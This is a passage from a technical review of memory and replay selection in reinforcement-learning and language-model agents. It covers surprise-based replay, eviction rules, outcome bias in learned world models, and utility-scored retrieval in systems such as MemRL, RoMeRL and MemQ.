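| By surprise, with equal quotas | 74.2% |

These figures come from runs with one replayed example for every two new ones. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the quotas and the timing of the updates, and a quarter from surprise. Surprise helped more when the agent replayed less, adding 1.7 points at one replayed example for every 16 new ones. This benefit disappeared in the smallest memory, which held 150 examples. Surprise also gave no gain over random replay when the model continued its general training on scientific and philosophical text, unless Hazard and colleagues added a second set of parameters that changed more slowly.

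Quotas probably explain much of the contrast with the driving experiment, because they prevent the imbalance that left four places for right turns. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify text from five datasets in sequence. Their surprise rule had no quotas, and memory filled up with the latest tasks. The model scored 60.9% with this rule, compared with 71.0% with a reservoir, so surprise can be a poor rule even for language tasks. However, they measured surprise differently, as the change in the model's uncertainty from one batch to the next. On question answering, where the tasks were more alike, surprise and the reservoir tied at 58.0.

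Another difference is that a stored text comes with its correct label, so a model can learn from it whatever else is in memory. What an agent learns from a transition often depends on other transitions, because of bootstrapping. Isele and Cosgun also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, and selecting examples by surprise preserved earlier learning fairly well without quotas, which fits this explanation. In Isele's later version of this test, accuracy on the first four pairs of digits fell to zero without a long-term store, but ended between 69% and 92% with a reservoir.

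Results also depend on which part of the text is scored for surprise. When Hazard and colleagues scored only the label instead of the whole text, accuracy on the 15 tasks fell to 61.2%. They suspect that memory filled up with examples from a few surprising classes and that other classes were never stored. Because the label is only a word or two, scoring the whole text mostly favours unusual inputs. Scoring only the label favours unusual outcomes, and that kind of selection shifts an estimate.

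This does not show that quotas would make the surprise rule work in the driving task, because the reward rule kept a balanced mix of tasks there and still failed.

### Eviction in language-model agents

Many eviction rules in language-model agents come from computer caches. The simplest is first-in-first-out, which removes the oldest entry. Others remove the least recently used or least frequently used entry. The MemoryBank system gives each entry a score that decays over time, in imitation of human forgetting. As *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out, the score resets whenever the agent accesses the entry, so in practice it tracks how recently the agent used that entry.

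*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) justifies removing the least recently used memories by modeling a memory's value as $v e^{-\lambda \times \text{age}}$, where $v$ is its initial value, so that older memories contribute less. But this assumes that memories start out about equally valuable. With λ = 0.1 per task, a memory that began with a value of 10 is still worth 1.35 after 20 tasks, so a strict recency rule would discard it before a new memory worth only 1. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) warns that simple rules can lose important but rarely needed information, and reports that in one set of tests, deletion based on a forgetting curve saved time and space but substantially reduced task performance. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), many systems avoid deleting certain memories where storage is cheap.

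Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested a more elaborate rule called TraceRetain. The agent used GPT-5 mini to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as putting a clean apple in the fridge. After each task it stored a summary of the attempt, and before each new one it retrieved the five most similar summaries. TraceRetain gives every memory a score

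$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

where each f is a feature of the memory and each w is its weight. The features include whether the attempt succeeded, how many steps it took, its age, how often and how recently the agent retrieved it, how specific it is, how much it duplicates other memories, and how useful it has been in later tasks. When the number of memories exceeds 50, the lowest-scoring one goes. One version of TraceRetain has fixed weights, and another searches for good weights on 20 practice tasks.

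On a run of 100 tasks, the choice of rule made little difference:

| Memory rule | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| TraceRetain, fixed weights | 99 |
| Unlimited memory | 99 |
| TraceRetain, searched weights | 97 |
| First-in-first-out | 97 |
| Least recently used | 96 |
| Random eviction | 96 |
| Decay over time | 96 |
| Least frequently used | 94 |
| No memory | 88 |

Having a memory clearly helped, but the differences among the rules could have been due to chance. On a second run, random eviction tied with the fixed-weight version of TraceRetain at 96. Reddy concludes that a simple rule is good enough when an agent's memories are mostly sound.

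Reddy then added three fake failures after every real memory, each with the same task description as that memory. TraceRetain with searched weights solved 97 tasks, unlimited memory 95 and first-in-first-out 94, again too close to rank. Retrieval quality differed more. Reddy counted a retrieved memory as relevant if it recorded a success on a similar task. The relevant share fell from 15.8% to 3.8% with first-in-first-out, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with TraceRetain. First-in-first-out dropped more partly because three-quarters of the entries were fake, which left it room for only 12 or 13 real memories.

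These results don't settle whether rewarding success in the score helped, because Reddy never tested that feature separately. In the ordinary runs, the agent succeeded so often that nearly every memory had the same value for the success feature. In the noisy run, every fake memory was a failure, so a preference for success was bound to remove them, and the relevance measure counted only successes. That measure was also a poor guide to performance. On 50 new tasks, the agent with unlimited memory had the highest share of relevant memories, 45.2%, but solved 47 tasks, compared with 49 using TraceRetain with searched weights and 48 using first-in-first-out. A fairer test of the success feature would include failures that contain a useful warning and successes that came from luck.

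## World models learned from selected experience

Selective memory can cause an agent to misjudge an action's value. If the agent also learns a world model from that memory, the model can mispredict what the action does, and that error affects every plan that includes the action.

### How selection changes the learned odds

Suppose an agent stands at a river. If it wades, it reaches the far bank with probability 0.2 and gets a reward of 10. The rest of the time, the current carries it to a landing downstream, where it gets nothing. It can also take a bridge for a guaranteed reward of 4. Wading earns 2 on average, so the bridge is better.

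A world model learns the probability of each outcome from the examples it trains on. If the agent replays each success w times as often as each failure, the model multiplies the true odds of success by w:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the true probability and p̂ the learned one. With w = 4, the odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the model predicts that wading works half the time. It still predicts the right reward for each bank, but an agent that plans with this model values wading at 5 and prefers it to the bridge.

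The error then spreads to earlier decisions. One step before the river is a village where the agent can collect a guaranteed reward of 4 or walk on. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking on is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent should stay. The model's estimate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent leaves, wades and gets a discounted 1.8 on average. This can happen even if all its memories of the village are accurate and evenly sampled. Q-learning would also pass the mistake back through bootstrapping, but only along transitions that it replays, whereas a planner makes the mistake wherever its model predicts a route to the river.

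Selecting whole episodes by their return also distorts the model's estimates for steps that brought no reward themselves. For example, a route might have two fords, each passable half the time, with a reward only for passing both. If the agent replays rewarded episodes three times as often as the rest, its model will estimate a 67% chance of passing the first ford and a 75% chance of passing the second. The predicted success rate for the route is then 50%, when the true rate is 25%.

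At least one published method prioritizes partly by return. Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, modified Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on trajectories the model imagines. They gave each stored trajectory the priority

$$(\lambda_r + \lambda_\delta\,\delta)\,R + \lambda_\epsilon\,\epsilon$$

where R is the return, δ is the error in the value estimate, ε is the error in reconstructing what the agent saw, and the λs are fixed weights. On all five tasks they tried, the model's training loss for predicting what happens next was lower than with uniform replay. This is some evidence that favouring high returns needn't harm a model. However, they ran each setting at most twice, and they did not measure error on failed episodes separately. The tasks were Atari games and simulated control problems, where there is little luck to over-sample.

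### Prioritizing what the model predicts badly

An earlier method, Curious Replay, ignores the return. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, designed it because Dreamer adapted slowly when its environment changed. With uniform replay, the agent spent too much of its training on old experience. Curious Replay gives a transition the priority

$$c\,\beta^{v} + (|L| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

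where v is the number of times the agent has replayed it, L is the model's loss on it at the last replay, and ε is a small constant. With c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, the first term falls by 30% at each replay and is down to about 8 after twenty. From then on, the priority depends increasingly on how badly the model predicts the transition.

In the main test, a curiosity-driven agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With uniform replay, the agent took ten times as long to start interacting with the ball as when the ball was there from the beginning. Its model also predicted the ball poorly, although the agent had seen it for tens of thousands of steps. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball more than six times sooner and soon modelled it accurately. The agent showed no sign of forgetting the ball after the researchers took it away.

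Curious Replay also helped in tasks with rewards. On three control tasks where the researchers removed restrictions on movement partway through, it reached an average return of 508 after another 250,000 steps, compared with 121 for uniform replay. On Crafter, a survival game in which each new tool opens up further tasks, it raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4, while prioritizing by TD error gave 17.0. It did not help overall on 20 control tasks that stayed the same, where DreamerV3 averaged 735 with it and 740 without. The older DreamerV2 fell from 716 to 644 with it.

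Any rule that favours high prediction error may keep selecting experiences for detail that nobody could predict. Kauvar and colleagues argue that replay is less vulnerable to this than exploration, because the model is fitting transitions that have already happened. They tested this by showing a random background image at every step, and Curious Replay did as well as uniform replay. But the noise was in every frame, so it probably raised all the priorities by similar amounts.

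Noise that makes one outcome rarer than another is a harder case. The bet that pays 100 with probability 0.01 is an example, if the model only has to predict whether it wins. The standard loss is −log of the probability the model gave to what happened. A correct model has a loss of 4.6 on a win and 0.01 on a losing bet, so the agent replays wins far more often than they occur. Curious Replay's published algorithm has no importance-sampling weights to correct this. With its exponent of α = 0.7, and once the count term has faded, the predicted chance of winning would settle at about 9%. A planner would then value the bet at about 9 instead of 1.

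A more recent method, *PROWL* (2026), prioritizes trajectories by learning progress as well as model error, which should keep it from replaying noise too often.

### When failures become rare in the buffer

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, trained a version of Dreamer on a grid game. The agent reads a short manual, works out which figures are the messenger, the goal and the enemy, and delivers a message. Wins were rare early in training. Once the agent was winning most games, wins filled the buffer even though no rule favoured them, so the model trained on few defeats.

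Nguyen and Lee thought this might harm the model's ability to generalize, though they didn't measure the harm. Their remedy sorts episodes into classes by total reward: 1.5 for a win, −0.5 for a defeat after picking up the message and −1 for a defeat without it. It then multiplies the prediction loss for each episode by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{episodes in the buffer}}{\text{episodes in the same class}}}$$

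If 4% of episodes are defeats of one kind and the rest are wins, each defeat is weighted by a factor of 5 and each win by 1.02, which raises the defeats' share of the total weight from 4% to 17%. Nguyen and Lee combined this weighting with Curious Replay's priorities and did not test it separately, so its contribution is unknown.

The remedy could introduce its own bias because the factor depends on the outcome. If defeats come from bad moves, the model only gets more training in predicting the results of bad moves. But if a move leads to a collision 4% of the time by chance, the same factors would train the model to predict a collision with 17% probability. The weighting applies only to predictions of the reward and of whether the game continues, so it would not directly change predictions of how the figures move.

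### Asking for a high return

Some agents without an explicit world model make a similar mistake. Decision Transformer, a sequence model, learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the current state and the return that followed. When an operator specifies a high return, the agent takes the kind of action that came before high returns in the data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why this fails when outcomes depend on chance. In their gambling example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. The first always pays 1, the second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. Two-thirds of the records with a return of 1 therefore show the first action, and one-third show the second. An agent asked for a return of 1 will choose the two actions in those proportions and average −0.17. More data would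 not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

As in hindsight replay, selecting records by their outcome changes the apparent effect of an action. Among records with a return of 1, the gamble always wins, because the records of its losses have a different return. Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting for that goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Selecting by return meets this condition in a deterministic environment, but usually not in a random one.

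Their correction, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar trajectories. A neural network first sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that reveal which actions the agent took and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict the environment's next state. This groups lucky and unlucky results of the same behaviour. ESPER then trains the agent on each cluster's average return. In the gambling example, the gamble's wins and losses would share a cluster with an average of −2.5, so a request for a return of 1 would lead only to the safe action.

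ESPER averaged the full 1.0 on the gambling task, while Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games, Decision Transformer won 57%, and Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that learns values, won 70%. Training on all five million steps of the 2048 data instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned agent. However, ESPER must first learn a reasonably good model of the environment, and its clustering is sensitive to the training settings.

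### Models that are accurate only where it matters

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent learning a world model should use its limited capacity for what planning needs. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update sets a state's value to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and the model's predictions. A model can therefore have the wrong probabilities and still be value equivalent to the real environment if these averages are correct. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such models can disregard parts of the environment unrelated to the task. For example, a model for an agent crossing a river could leave out the ripples.

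Recent measurements support judging world models by the decisions they lead to. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tracked a world model through training on three tasks. Its prediction error fell by 82%, 68% and 28%, but its error in predicting the differences between actions' results fell by only 22%, 30% and 1%. Most of the improvement was in error common to all the actions, and reducing that error doesn't help an agent choose between them. The paper reports only one training run per task.

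Does this defence cover a model trained on reward-weighted data? In the river example, the error in the value of wading is

$$(\hat p - p) \times (\text{value of far bank} - \text{value of landing}) = 0.3 \times 10 = 3$$

If the two places gave the same reward, the error would be zero, but reward weighting would not have changed the probabilities either. Reward weighting distorts a model most where outcomes differ in reward, which is where value equivalence requires the model to be accurate.

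The defence works better for other kinds of skew. An agent may safely have a poor model of scenery, or of distant places that no good plan would pass through, provided the model doesn't wrongly predict high rewards there. Some errors are also too small to matter. If crossing the bridge gave a reward of 6, the agent would correctly choose it whether it valued wading at 2 or at 5, even though the error would keep its model from being value equivalent.

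Both excuses can fail when the reward changes. Suppose the reward of 10 moves from the far bank to the landing downstream, and taking the bridge is now worth 6. Wading is worth 8, because the current carries the agent to the landing 80% of the time. The model's estimate of that chance is still 50%, so the agent values wading at 5 and takes the bridge. The same error that made the agent overvalue wading before now makes it undervalue wading. Learning the new rewards doesn't fix this, because the error is in the transition probabilities. A model that was truly value equivalent for the old task can fail too. If it had merged two equally worthless landings into one, it couldn't direct the agent to the one that now has a reward. Kauvar and colleagues say that Curious Replay isn't designed for changing rewards.

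### Measured errors on successes and failures

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how strongly an agent favors rewarded experience in replay and then measured its world model's errors separately for good and bad outcomes. The closest evidence comes from robot world models, which predict what a camera will see after a robot acts and are trained mostly on successful demonstrations.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested 12 such models and configurations on actions that should fail, such as releasing an object too early. It calls the tendency to predict success anyway "optimism bias". Further training on mostly successful data raised one model's task-completion score on normal actions from 14 to 92 but lowered its score for correctly predicting failures from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger model improved just as much on normal actions, but its failure-prediction score stayed at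 12.8.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, ran a more controlled test. They trained the same model on different mixtures of simulated robot experience and measured, in pixels, how far off its predictions of an object's position were. Each mixture that included failures was half successful holding and half failed grasps.

| Training data | Failed grasp, gripper closed | Failed grasp, gripper open | Successful holding |
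|---|---|---|---|
| Successful holding only | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| With closed-gripper failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| With open-gripper failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| With both kinds | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

The success-only model was the most accurate on successes and the least accurate on failures. This is good evidence that selecting by outcome affects what a model can predict. But the failed grasps involved different robot movements from the successful ones, so the model lacked examples of certain actions. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned the wrong odds for an action it had seen, which is what happens in the river example.

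Gaps in the training data may explain many of these errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in states and actions with little data. Sampling evenly across tasks rather than video frames reduced these errors. This method doesn't depend on outcomes, so it avoids the bias that balancing by return can introduce.

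A world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations can still predict failure. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that produced realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object. The evidence is a set of examples, not an error rate, and the model may have learned about failure in its earlier training. A model's predictions can also be too pessimistic. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a driving model accurately predicted ordinary rewards near zero but overestimated how often serious failures such as collisions would occur.

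If a model overpredicts success, replaying stored failures more often may not be enough. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 484 action sequences that they had confirmed would fail in simulation. After further training on the official data, the model rated 80% of them as successes. Sampling the failures already in those data more often lowered this only to 78%. They then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions, and trained the model on the results. The share fell to 30%, with a range of 30% to 43% across four training runs.

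One possible reason is that if a log contains only one action for each situation, a model can fit it perfectly while ignoring the action. Replaying the log more often doesn't change that. The altered demonstrations show different actions from the same starting point. In a comparison with equal numbers of failures, the model's ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 with fresh failures from the robot's own policy. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared starting points may not fully explain the result.

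The repaired model also rated more real successes as failures, 38% compared with 31%. On a separate set of longer tasks, it rated almost everything as a failure, as the original model had, so its low optimism on those tasks does not show that it was accurate. Better predictions did not improve the robot's performance. Across four sets of tasks, the robot succeeded 96.6% of the time with the repaired model and 96.8% with the model trained only on the official data.

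## Retrieval scores in language-model agents

A language-model agent can fit only a few entries from a large memory bank into its prompt, so it usually scores the entries and includes the highest-ranked ones. A replay priority makes some memories more likely to be sampled than others, but with a ranking, an entry just below the cutoff has no effect on the current task. The agent also has no equivalent of an importance-sampling weight to correct for this selection.

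### Recency, relevance and importance

Many later systems copied their scoring rule from *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. A language model controls each character, whose memory bank is a running list of short observations. When a character has to act or answer a question, the system scores each memory on three things.

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation, which the system measures by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by the language model. The system rescales each of these to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight:

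$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{relevance} + \text{importance}$$

The model rates a memory's importance only once, when the character forms it. The rating measures how poignant the memory is, and the prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Since the top of the scale covers both very bad and very good events, the rule weights memories by salience rather than reward.

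If the ratings in a bank run from 1 to 9, the date has a rescaled importance of 0.875 and the cleaning has 0.125. When the two memories are equally recent, the cleaning ranks higher only if its relevance exceeds the date's by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A character asked how its week went would therefore tend to retrieve the dramatic moments, and might describe an ordinary week as eventful. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, which makes it easier to retrieve again.

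Importance ratings also affect the character's general beliefs. Once the ratings of recent events total more than 150, the model draws broader conclusions from the character's memories and stores them as new memories. This takes about 15 events rated 10, or about 75 rated 2.

This preference suits simulated townspeople, who were meant to behave believably, because real people also dwell on break-ups. It is less suitable for an agent that has to judge how often something happens. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

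Some systems define importance differently. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a coding agent whose model rates how relevant a memory is likely to be later in the work. The retrieval score gives recency a weight of 0.5, relevance 3 and importance 2, so importance supplies up to 36% of the total. Likely relevance is closer to usefulness than poignancy is, but the rating is still a guess that doesn't depend on whether the memory later helped.

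### Learning a utility score from results

*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that guess with feedback. Each entry in its memory bank contains a task description, a record of what the agent did and a utility score. The language model never changes.

MemRL retrieves memories in two steps. It first finds up to five or ten memories whose task descriptions are similar enough to the current task. If there are none, the agent works without memory. It then re-ranks these candidates by

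$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity} + \lambda \times \text{utility}$$

where λ is between 0 and 1, and similarity and utility are on a common scale. The top three or five go into the prompt. When the task is over, the agent receives a reward r and updates the utility score Q of each memory that was in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate α is 0.3. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a memory with a score of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a success and falls to 0.35 after a failure. Every memory in the prompt gets the same reward, whether or not the agent used it. The agent then adds a summary of the new attempt to the bank, which starts a separate feedback loop.

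Zhang and colleagues compared MemRL with retrieval by similarity alone and with MemP, a system that turns past attempts into step-by-step procedures. These are the success rates on the last of ten passes through the same tasks:

| Tasks | No memory | Similarity only | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 48.5% | 47.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Operating system | 67.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
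| Database | 86.0% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Household simulator | 77.7% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 94.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7% | 43.0% | 52.2% | 57.0% |

On the operating-system tasks, λ = 0.5 worked best. With λ = 0, the agent couldn't filter out memories that looked relevant but didn't help. With λ near 1, its performance became unstable and it retrieved memories that fitted the task poorly.

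Repeating the same tasks makes memory look more useful than it would be on new ones, because the agent can retrieve its own earlier attempt at the same question. This is clear on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions have little in common. A version of MemRL that used only feedback from the same question solved 61.0% of them at least once, compared with 60.6% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on this test to memorising solutions. On new tasks from the other four benchmarks, MemRL averaged 79.4%, compared with 76.5% for retrieval by similarity alone and 76.6% for MemP.

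The size of the gain also depends on the model. In the household simulator, MemRL beat MemP by 14 points with GPT-4o-mini but by only 6 with the stronger GPT-5-mini. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that, in general, results for agent memory vary a lot with the underlying model. It adds that many memory benchmarks are small enough for a modern model to read all the relevant material in a single prompt.

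### What the utility score converges to

Zhang and colleagues prove that a memory's utility score for a given task converges, on average, to the expected reward from using it on that task. With α = 0.3, less than 3% of the initial error remains after ten updates. The proof assumes that the model, the grading and the distribution of tasks stay fixed, and that the agent keeps using the memory on that task. Individual scores keep fluctuating. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a memory's score will typically be about 0.17 above or below 0.8.

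MemRL stores only one score per memory, however, so the score is an average over all the tasks for which the agent retrieves that memory. This mix of tasks changes as the scores change. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scores and retrieval choices eventually stabilize together because updating each in turn improves the same objective. This argument applies better to a fixed memory bank than to a growing one, where new entries keep changing what the agent retrieves.

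A bigger problem is that even a fully converged score doesn't measure how much a memory helps. Suppose one memory only advises the agent to work carefully, which makes no difference. The agent retrieves it on tasks it would solve 80% of the time anyway, so its utility score settles around 0.8. A second memory contains a useful trick that raises the success rate on hard tasks from 30% to 50%, so its score settles around 0.5.

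Suppose the agent then faces a hard task that is equally similar to both memories. MemRL ranks the useless memory first. If the prompt has room for only one, the agent succeeds 30% of the time instead of 50%. Ranking by improvement would score the useless memory 0 and the other 0.2, so the agent would retrieve the useful one.

The similarity filter should make this less common. Similar tasks tend to be about equally hard, so the success rates without memory should usually be closer than in this example. The useful memory may also be among the three to five included in the prompt. But tasks with similar descriptions can still differ in difficulty, and the utility score does not correct for this.

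Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between utility scores and success. The agent succeeded on 21.5% of tasks when the scores were lowest and 88.1% when they were highest. This shows that the scores predict success, but not that the memories cause it. A useless memory that the agent retrieves only on easy tasks would fit the same pattern.

They acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide credit among several memories in one prompt, and suggest Shapley values as a possible solution. A Shapley value averages what a memory adds to every possible combination of the others. Five memories can form 32 combinations, so an exact calculation would mean running each task at least 32 times.

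### The memory-reward trap

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse this problem formally. They define four quantities for each memory:

- μ, the observed utility, is the average reward on tasks where the agent retrieved the memory.
- v₁ is the average reward if the system forces the agent to retrieve it.
- v₀ is the average reward if the system forces the agent to do without it, with the same mix of tasks and the same other memories.
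- θ = v₁ − v₀ is the causal utility, the difference that the memory makes.

MemRL's score estimates μ, although θ is what matters for choosing a memory. The gap between them is

$$\mu - \theta = v_0 + a, \qquad a = \mu - v_1$$

The first part, v₀, is how well the agent would have done without the memory. The second, a, is the bias from when the agent retrieves the memory and which other memories it retrieves with it. For instance, the agent may often retrieve a memory alongside a better one that produces all of the improvement.

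Yang and colleagues say that a memory is in a "memory-reward trap" when it doesn't help (θ is zero or negative) but the observed reward is higher than v₀. The advice to work carefully can meet this definition. If half of all tasks are easy (80% success) and half are hard (30%), the average success rate without the memory, v₀, is 0.55. An agent that retrieves the advice only on easy tasks observes a utility of 0.8, so a is 0.25 and the memory is in the trap.

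If v₀ covers only the easy tasks, it is also 0.8 and the same memory is not in the trap, but MemRL would still rank that memory above the useful trick. The ranking can therefore be wrong even when no memory is in the trap, because the agent retrieves different memories on tasks of different difficulty. If v₀ + a were the same for every candidate, it would not affect their order.

More experience doesn't remove the gap. If the score is a plain average over n independent retrievals, and the rewards have variance σ², its expected squared error as an estimate of causal utility is

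$$(v_0 + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

For the useless advice, v₀ + a is 0.8 and σ² is 0.16. The error is 0.656 after ten retrievals and 0.640 after a thousand, because more retrievals shrink only the second term. MemRL's running update has the same bias, and it also keeps some of the variance because its learning rate is constant.

An agent could measure causal utility directly by withholding memories at random and comparing the results, but this would take many trials. To estimate the benefit of the useful trick with a standard error of five percentage points, it would need about 184 hard tasks with the memory and 184 without it.

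### Why exploring more can backfire

Another weakness of MemRL is that feedback spreads over more memories as the bank grows. On the operating-system tasks, the share of memories with no feedback rose from about 29% to 45%. This seems to call for more retrieval. A common remedy in reinforcement learning is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives a bonus to options the agent has rarely tried.

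Yang and colleagues tested this by deleting the key content from 10% of the memories from the first round of tasks. They kept the titles, so the agent would still retrieve these memories. A blank memory can't help, so any credit it gets is unearned. After ten rounds, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average positive updates per blank memory | Blank share of bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | 79.2% | 3.7 | 1.02% |
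| MemRL with exploration bonus | 78.4% | 7.2 | 1.20% |
| RoMeRL | 82.0% | 2.4 | 0.15% |

The bonus nearly doubled the number of times that blank memories received credit, which is good evidence that exploration spreads unearned credit. The count leaves out negative updates, though, so it doesn't show how high those memories' scores rose. Success dropped by only four tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that spreading unearned credit makes the agent worse.

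MemRL also did little to remove memories with an empty step. Their share of the memory bank fell from 10% to about 1%, roughly what would happen if the bank only grew tenfold. Retrieving one of these memories could lead the agent to write a new one with the same empty step.

### Four slots for each task

RoMeRL, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, limits the number of memories that can collect credit. For each task, it keeps at most four:

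| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Lasting success | The most efficient successful attempt |
| Recovery | The first success after a failure |
| Lasting failure | The failed attempt with the highest utility score, if that is above a starting threshold |
| Recent failure | The latest failed attempt |

When a new attempt replaces an old one, it keeps the slot's utility score. The agent doesn't have to learn the score from scratch, but the new memory starts with a score based on earlier results rather than its own. The resulting error shrinks as feedback arrives, with about 17% left after five updates at RoMeRL's learning rate of 0.3.

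With fewer memories, each one gets more feedback. A misleading memory also has less chance to persist, because a new attempt may replace it. Yang and colleagues show that if a slot goes bad with probability at most g at each step, and a bad slot recovers with probability at least c, the long-run share of bad slots is at most g/(g + c). With g = 0.1 and c = 0.3, this bound is one slot in four. They did not estimate g and c in practice, which would require paired runs with and without each memory.

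RoMeRL performed best overall, averaging 75.3% across ten scores, compared with 72.4% for MemRL. More than half of this gain came from two kinds of household task, and RoMeRL scored slightly lower than MemRL on two of the ten scores. It also made 21% fewer calls to the language model, and its memory bank was 84% smaller. On the operating-system tasks, the share of memories without feedback fell to 9%, and the average number of updates per memory rose from about 5 to 30.

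A smaller bank doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Yang and colleagues limited MemRL to four memories per task, it solved 80.6% of the operating-system tasks and 64.5% of the database tasks, compared with 82.4% and 68.0% for RoMeRL. Which four memories are kept therefore seems to matter too.

Unlike MemRL, RoMeRL reserves space for failures. At the end of the operating-system tasks, only a third of its memories came from successes, compared with 77% for MemRL. Failures made up about 20% of its memories with utility scores above 0.9, compared with 5% for MemRL. Removing the slot for lasting failures lowered the success rate, which is some evidence that a memory bank dominated by successes leaves out useful information.

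Notes about failures don't always deserve their high scores, however. In one case, the agent retrieved a note about a failed attempt to archive log files while it worked on a similar task. The note ranked fourth, and the new task succeeded. Yang and colleagues point out that the shared reward may have credited the note even though nobody had checked its advice.

RoMeRL still uses the same update as MemRL, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the credit problem. If the useless advice and the useful trick both held slots, RoMeRL would rank them in the same wrong order. It keeps fewer memories with misleading scores, and keeps them for less time, but its scores still don't measure how useful a memory is.

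### Passing credit to earlier memories

MemRL and RoMeRL reward only the memories in the current prompt. But an older memory may also deserve some credit if it helped the agent solve the earlier task that produced one of those memories. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records which memories were in the prompt when the agent created each new one. These links form a family tree in which the retrieved memories are the parents of the new memory.

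After each task, MemQ calculates an error for every memory m that the agent retrieved:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(\text{new memory}) - Q(m)$$

This is a TD error, with the newly written memory in place of the next state. The score goes beyond a success rate because a memory also gets credit for leading to another valuable memory. MemQ then passes a shrinking part of the error back through the family tree. If the error halves at each step, parents get half of it and grandparents get a quarter.

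On new tasks from five benchmarks, MemQ averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.7% for MemP and 53.2% for MemRL. MemRL had beaten MemP on new tasks in earlier tests but did not here, even though largely the same team ran both sets of tests. On repeated tasks, MemRL still beat MemP, by 67.3% to 63.7%, but MemQ reached 71.5%.

Liao and colleagues also tested MemQ without passing errors to earlier generations. Success on new tasks fell by 8.6 points on a coding benchmark, 4.4 on one that tests the use of software functions and 4.9 on one for data science. The coding result varied by about 3 points between runs, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. Passing back a moderate amount of error usually worked best, and passing credit too far back could lower performance.

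The benefit was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. MemQ answered 98.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly after repeated passes, but only 61.7% of new questions, compared with 60.8% for the best competing method. Here the agent had mostly learned the answers to particular questions, so its high score on repeated questions was a poor indicator of how well its memory would work elsewhere.

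MemQ's links record which memories were in the prompt but not whether they helped. The advice to work carefully would therefore receive credit from its own tasks and from successful tasks that used its descendants. An overrated memory could also help maintain its own high score. A new memory starts with the average score of its parents and keeps that score if the agent never retrieves it, but the parents' targets include it anyway.

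As with MemRL, the scores predict success. In a test of workflow automation, the success rate was 16.7% when the top-ranked memory scored in the lowest range and 91.5% when it scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liao and colleagues recorded the scores before each attempt, so its result could not have influenced them. Differences in task difficulty could still explain much of the pattern.

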